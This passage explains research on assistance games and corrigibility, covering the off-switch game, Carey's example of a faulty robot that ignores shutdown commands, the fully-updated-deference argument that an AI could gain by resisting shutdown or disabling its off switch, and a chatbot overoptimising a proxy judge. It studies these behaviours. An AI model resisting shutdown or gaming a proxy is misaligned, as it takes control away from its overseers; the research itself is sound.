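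| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Round | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If the three values are equally likely, a robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, as the literal optimiser does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample possible true rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result, which here goes around the lava.

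They tested their method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Robots using the method entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that optimised their reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors' readings had matched throughout training but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A literal robot could head for the lava if its reward relied on the second sensor, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

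In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious robot still avoided lava. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

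The method's caution can also make the robot miss good outcomes. The table would look the same if the unfamiliar cell contained a pot of gold, so the robot would avoid that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should instead use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. They also acknowledge that the inference requires solving many planning problems, and that it can't find the true reward if none of the candidates is close to it.

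### The off-switch game

Asking the designer turns the problem into an interaction. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. They try to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for the person's goal. R is the shared reward, and γ, which is at most 1, gives less weight to later steps. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches the person. The person may also act in order to inform it, for instance by demonstrating a task more slowly than usual.

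A well-known version concerns switching a machine off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot three options. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, who knows this value, and switching off is worth 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot's gain from waiting is

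Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead.

Suppose the robot gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 7 on average, because she stops the plan when it is bad. The robot therefore gains 3 on average by leaving its off switch alone.

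But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot gains by waiting only if e is below 30%. Once the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so the limit drops to 5%. In this example, the robot has reason to defer only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Sometimes this is what we want, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child switch it off.

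Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions depend on the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

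Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the same paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many possible actions.

A person may also know less than the machine about the situation. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves this out, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds it. In that game, a machine that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer. The paper also finds that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less.

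### Wrong assumptions about goals and people

The robot's reasons for accepting correction depend on its starting assumptions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove them. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The plan is worth 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the plan is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses the plan whatever θ is. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The other cases can't gain enough to offset this, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

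A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot takes the command as information about θ, and no information about θ could make the plan look bad to it. If the programmers instead make the robot obey shutdown commands whatever it calculates, the person can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9 points. But the faulty robot will avoid situations where the command works if it can gain anything by doing so.

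A large reward for shutting down would make even a robot without the fault shut down instead of working. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is faulty. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and he leaves open how to achieve that.

A machine can have the right list of goals and still misread what a person wants. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move. A machine that assumes people always choose well would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

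*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a less obvious mistake. A person and a robot are building with blocks and have stacked one on another. To build shape A, the next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person is equally likely to choose any useful move, as someone working alone might be. Under that assumption, she places the next block at the side with probability 1 if she wants A and ½ if she wants B.

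Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability for A. When the person puts a block at the side, this rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. B is still more probable, so the robot finishes it by adding a block on top. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot's probability for B rises to 100%. She ends up with B whatever she does, although the robot has a sensible list of goals and updates its probabilities correctly.

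The robot can fix this by assuming that the person also considers what it will infer from her move. If she had wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal joint strategy in games where it matches each goal to a distinct action. They tested it only on simple block-building tasks. If someone who wants B puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot, the robot will wrongly infer that they want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

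### When the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI is unsure which of three objectives is right. While pursuing one of them, it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It concludes that this objective is wrong and gives equal odds to the other two. A compromise between them would score 4 on the true objective. The programmers know which is right and would score 6 without the AI, so the AI does better by shutting down. But if it could stay on, study people until it knew the right objective, and then score 9, it would have a reason to resist shutdown. It would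 have this reason even before learning anything, provided it could foresee that outcome.

Making the objective impossible to learn wouldn't solve the problem. The AI has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour depends on the true objective, and in that case the AI can learn about the objective from their behaviour. Arbital argues that an AI with doubts it could never resolve would end up optimising an average of the possible objectives, much as if its objective were fixed.

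Defenders of assistance games can reply that if the AI learns the right objective, people lose nothing when it stays on. In the example, they get 9 instead of 6. The danger arises when the AI's starting assumptions rule out the right objective or lead it to misread the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it will study people closely, but no answer they give about colours will teach it that they don't want the paperclips.

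Arbital largely accepts this reply. It argues that if anyone could specify starting assumptions that reliably led to the right values, most of the problem would be solved. But nobody knows how to do so, and people want an off switch precisely because they may have got the assumptions wrong. Uncertainty can still make a limited system easier to correct while it has much to learn. It can't guarantee this for a system that can predict what it will later conclude, so there is still a case for a separate means of shutdown.

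### Building houses in Minecraft

An assistance game is hard to solve because the machine has to plan for many possible goals and for how people will react to what it does. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistance game based on the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten block types including air. Each correct change to the grid earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

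Proximal policy optimisation, the method that trained the ant-like robot on changing floors, did badly here. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the method, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and a separate search program uses these estimates to compare possible actions. The method extends AlphaZero, which can look ahead in chess because it is given the rules and the goal. With the same simulated person, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

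The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Simulated people that only tried to maximise their reward built far too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Those that only imitated the recordings were too slow. The best ones combined imitation with planning and completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to real people's 80%.

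In the final comparison, the simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and an expert human assistant's at 4.0. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

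These results show that an uncertain assistant can be useful in a game with an enormous number of goals. They don't show what happens when its starting assumptions are badly wrong, because the training and test houses came from the same collection and the score was exact. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the assistant with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply in this game.

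They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. A simulated user would have a task that the chatbot has to work out over several messages, and a language model that can see the task would judge whether the chatbot completed it. This would reward the chatbot for asking useful questions, but the judge would be a proxy that the chatbot could overoptimise. In programming, hidden tests could replace the judge.

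*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much computation is needed to assist a person whose preferences are hidden. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. With ten possible preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ joint strategies, or about 30 billion. The paper's algorithms avoid searching through them all and, over many rounds, guarantee an average reward approaching at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint strategy would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, a claim about computation that most experts think is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm, which real users won't do exactly.

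### What if there is no fixed answer to learn?

Most of these methods assume that the person's goal stays the same while the machine learns about it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before the game begins. They prove that learning is fundamentally limited if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as Bob's did when the AI system showed him conspiracy theories.

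Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine can be uncertain about this too, but watching her choices won't show which version of her should count.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone deciding between a career abroad and caring for a parent at home may have no rate, even a hidden one, at which they would trade one for the other. If so, an assistance game assigns probabilities to possible utility functions when none of them is correct. A machine might still predict most of that person's choices well, but more observation would make it more confident about a utility function the person doesn't have.

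*The Specification Trap* also warns that a reward inferred from people's behaviour may no longer apply once a machine has changed their surroundings. Inverse reward design partly addresses this by treating a written reward as evidence only about the conditions its designer considered. Alice's robot could then notice that its instructions don't cover lava, and go round it. If a machine changed the surroundings so much that every route was unfamiliar, it would have no safe detour and would need to ask before going further.
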